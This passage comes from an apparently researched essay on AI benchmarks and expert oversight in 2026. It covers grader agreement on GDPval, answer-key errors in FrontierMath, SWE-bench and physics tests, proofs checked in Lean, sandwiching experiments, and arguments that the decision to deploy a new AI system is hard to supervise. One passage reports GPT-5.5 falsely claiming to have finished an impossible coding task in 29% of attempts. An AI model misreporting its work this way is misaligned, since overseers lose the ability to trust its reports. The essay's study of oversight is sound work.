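These figures count ties in the model's favour, so 50% does not mean equality. If graders call a share t of the comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly, the model scores

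t + (1 − t)/2 = 0.5 + t/2

If a fifth of comparisons were ties, a model as good as the professionals would get 60%. GPT-5.5 got 84.9%. An equally good model would get that score only if about 70% of comparisons were ties, which is unlikely. So by April 2026, professionals in these occupations usually preferred the model's work to their peers', at least on tasks of this kind.

The graders often disagreed with one another, however. Two graders gave the same verdict 71% of the time. If each grader independently picks the better version with probability q, then

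q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71, which gives q ≈ 0.82

Under this simple model, work that was always better than the professional's would win only about 82% of its comparisons. GPT-5.5's score is already at that level, although graders probably agree more when one version is far better. GDPval may therefore have little room left to measure a further lead over professionals. Patwardhan and colleagues foresaw this and suggested replacing the human version with the work of a stronger model, with professionals still judging the comparisons.

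A preference is also a poor measure of correctness. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall in 2025 and excelled at formatting and slide layout, but GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Graders may also have recognised some models by their style, such as the frequent dashes in OpenAI's output. Win rates don't reflect how bad the losses are. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other professionals re-rate GPT-5's losing work, the professionals rated about 29% of it bad or worse, including 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. They rated another 23% better than the human version.

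GDPval's prompts also give the model everything it needs. When the team cut them to 42% of their length, so that GPT-5 had to work out where to find data and how to approach the task, it did worse. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two similar tests for Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They concluded that high scores would not mean that a model could do a whole job, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

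### Errors in the answer key

Graders who compare two pieces of work don't need an answer key, but most of the recorded cases of models overtaking experts depend on one. In 2026, several audits found that answer keys written and checked by experts contained far more errors than their users had assumed.

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the human review that followed, published on 12 June, found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

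Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, had 50 problems, of which Epoch corrected 12 and removed 7. If each of those 19 errors made the right answer score as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. In that case, the 39.6% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5 Pro in April was nearly two-thirds of the highest achievable score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98% on Tier 4 in September, after the correction. Comparing the two scores overstates how much models improved over the summer, because part of the rise came from correcting the test. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it.

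SWE-bench Verified uses tests as the answer key for its 500 programming problems, which human developers screened for OpenAI in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models failed most often and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. A programmer who solved every problem correctly could therefore have scored as low as 84%.

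OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. A model that remembers the original patch can pass even an unfair test, because its code matches what the test requires. Unfair tests therefore mainly lower the scores of models that work out their own solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, audited six physics tests with a team of physicists, mostly at Yale University, and assigned each problem to someone who worked in its subfield. They examined 308 cases in which a model's answer had seemed wrong. The model had made a genuine mistake in only 19. In 194 cases the question or its official answer was at fault, and in 95 the grading software had rejected a correct answer, for instance because the model wrote P/(3√6) where the key had √6P/18.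 The three tests that specialists had written from scratch changed as follows for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | Score before the audit | Score afterwards | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 47.3% | 78.7% | 116 of 202 |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) | 61.0% | 87.2% | 49 of 50 |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 32.3% | 87.5% | 54 of 70 |

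The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is probably overstated. The physicists audited only the 98 questions on which all the model's attempts had been marked wrong, and removed 86 as flawed. They did not check the other 104, where a faulty key might have matched the model's answer by chance. The CMT-Benchmark result is more convincing, because they reviewed its questions whether or not the model had failed them, and repaired 29 instead of discarding them. But they saw the model's answers while they worked, and a persuasive wrong derivation may have swayed some of them. For CritPt, they had to derive the solutions themselves because the official ones are secret. They left 14 questions unreviewed, partly because they had nobody in the right subfields.

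Errors like these can shrink a model's measured lead over experts or even hide it. Suppose a tenth of the answers in a key are wrong, and a model is right on 95% of all questions. It scores at most

0.9 × 95% = 85.5%

when it never happens to repeat the key's mistakes. Suppose also that experts get 70% of the sound questions right, and that they make the same mistake as the key on 70% of the flawed ones, perhaps because they learned from the same textbooks as the people who wrote it. They score 70%, so the model's measured lead is 15.5 points. Their true accuracy is at most 66%, so the real lead is at least 29 points.

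Errors in the answer key could affect the dates in earlier sections. They can cap a model's score, as may have happened on QuALITY, so that a model well ahead of the experts appears only to match them. These errors would matter much less on a test where the experts and the key share few mistakes.

### Checks that need no expert

A model that outscores experts on an exam isn't necessarily better at judging, and OpenAI gave a similar caution about o1 outscoring the PhDs it recruited. An exam question has one answer and includes the information needed to find it. A physicist who scores lower on such questions may still be better at noticing that a question or its official answer is wrong. Ansari's physicists noticed such errors in 194 cases.

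Checking can also be quicker than solving. In GDPval, professionals estimated that the tasks took them an average of 404 minutes, while graders needed 109 minutes to assess a piece of work. Patwardhan and colleagues used this to calculate what a professional gains by having a model try the task once, reviewing the result, and redoing the work if it isn't good enough. If the model takes M minutes, the review R and the work itself H, and the model's work is good enough with probability w, the expected time is

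M + R + (1 − w) × H

GPT-5 needed about 5 minutes, so reviewing saves time when w is above roughly 28%. But the formula assumes the reviewer can tell good work from bad. The graders had a colleague's version to compare with the model's, which a real overseer would lack, and they still disagreed with each other on 29% of comparisons.

Some work can be checked without expert judges. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that an internal version of GPT-5.5 had found a proof about Ramsey numbers, which describe how large a network must be before it is certain to contain a particular kind of pattern. People later verified the proof in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. If Lean accepts a proof, people don't need to be better mathematicians than the model, or even follow the argument. They only need to make sure that the formal statement matches what they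 meant.

Lean also avoids a problem with FrontierMath, which accepts answers as computer code and marks them automatically, but compares them with an answer that a person worked out. Lean compares a proof with the rules of logic. Software tests fall between the two, since anybody can run a program, but somebody has to decide what it should do and write tests for it. SWE-bench's tests rejected correct programs, and the simple tests that Wen's students wrote accepted wrong ones.

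How far such checks can replace experts depends on how much important work they cover. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argued that these checks leave out much of the research that oversight is meant to protect. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what is correct, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. In others, human judgment is systematically flawed, and they put many research decisions in this group. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether.

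Their main concern is the decision whether a new AI system is safe to deploy. Nobody can settle it by releasing the system and waiting for harm, so researchers have to infer the answer from indirect evidence and combine many studies that may share a flaw. Suppose ten studies all point to safety, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were misleading would be about one in ten million:

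0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least 5%. Lean can't determine how likely the assumption is to be false.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect training on human approval to make the remaining errors harder to find, as happened on a small scale in Wen's experiments. The rest of their case is still mostly an argument. One of their examples from current models is GPT-5.5, which falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of attempts. The testers caught these false claims, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are fairly easy to catch today.

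Science has usually recovered from bad judgment because later experiments expose it. Bowkis and colleagues reply that this works less well where hypotheses are hard to test, and that a mistaken decision to deploy a dangerous system might leave no time to correct the mistake. Their objection is strongest for deployment decisions. In most fields, people can later correct an expert reference that turns out to be wrong, as Epoch did with FrontierMath.

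### Where experts can still check the result

Experts were still ahead on some work in 2026. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed automated tests. On 2 November the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test of long assignments in eleven fields. The best model completed only 12% of the work, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. In one finance task, the model has to find the facts it needs in about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company.

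Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. Safety filters held back Claude and Astra in biology, cybersecurity and alignment, and Astra would lead without those three fields. Neither account includes scores for professionals on the same tasks, so it is an assumption that experts would score higher, though a reasonable one for work that junior staff do every day.

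A sandwiching experiment also needs a model that can do much of the task. If every model scores zero in law, non-experts may have no ability to draw out of them, unless the pass-or-fail marking hides partly correct work. Unsolved research problems are also unsuitable, because no expert knows the answers. Ansari and colleagues gave AI agents several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents did not fully solve any of them, and nobody could have scored a non-expert who supervised the agents.

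Sandwiching experiments are better suited to questions where a model is unreliable and specialists can tell when it is wrong. On the audited physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 78.7% of attempts, but it got 91.4% of the questions right at least once in four attempts. A physics student who picked one of the four answers at random would score about 79%, while a student who always recognised a right answer would score 91%. A good method of oversight could make up that difference, and physicists could check the outcome. GLM-5.3-Flash, a weaker model, scored 51.1% and 78.5% on the same measures, which leaves more than twice as much room for improvement. Using a weaker model makes the experiment easier to set up, but researchers then learn less about overseeing the strongest models.

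Bowkis and colleagues propose something similar for research judgment, using tasks that specialists can supervise easily and non-specialists cannot. They also suggest having non-experts, helped by a model, try to reach the same results as research projects that finished after the model's training data ends. The specialists who score these attempts don't have to be better researchers than the model, because they can judge partly by how the research turned out.
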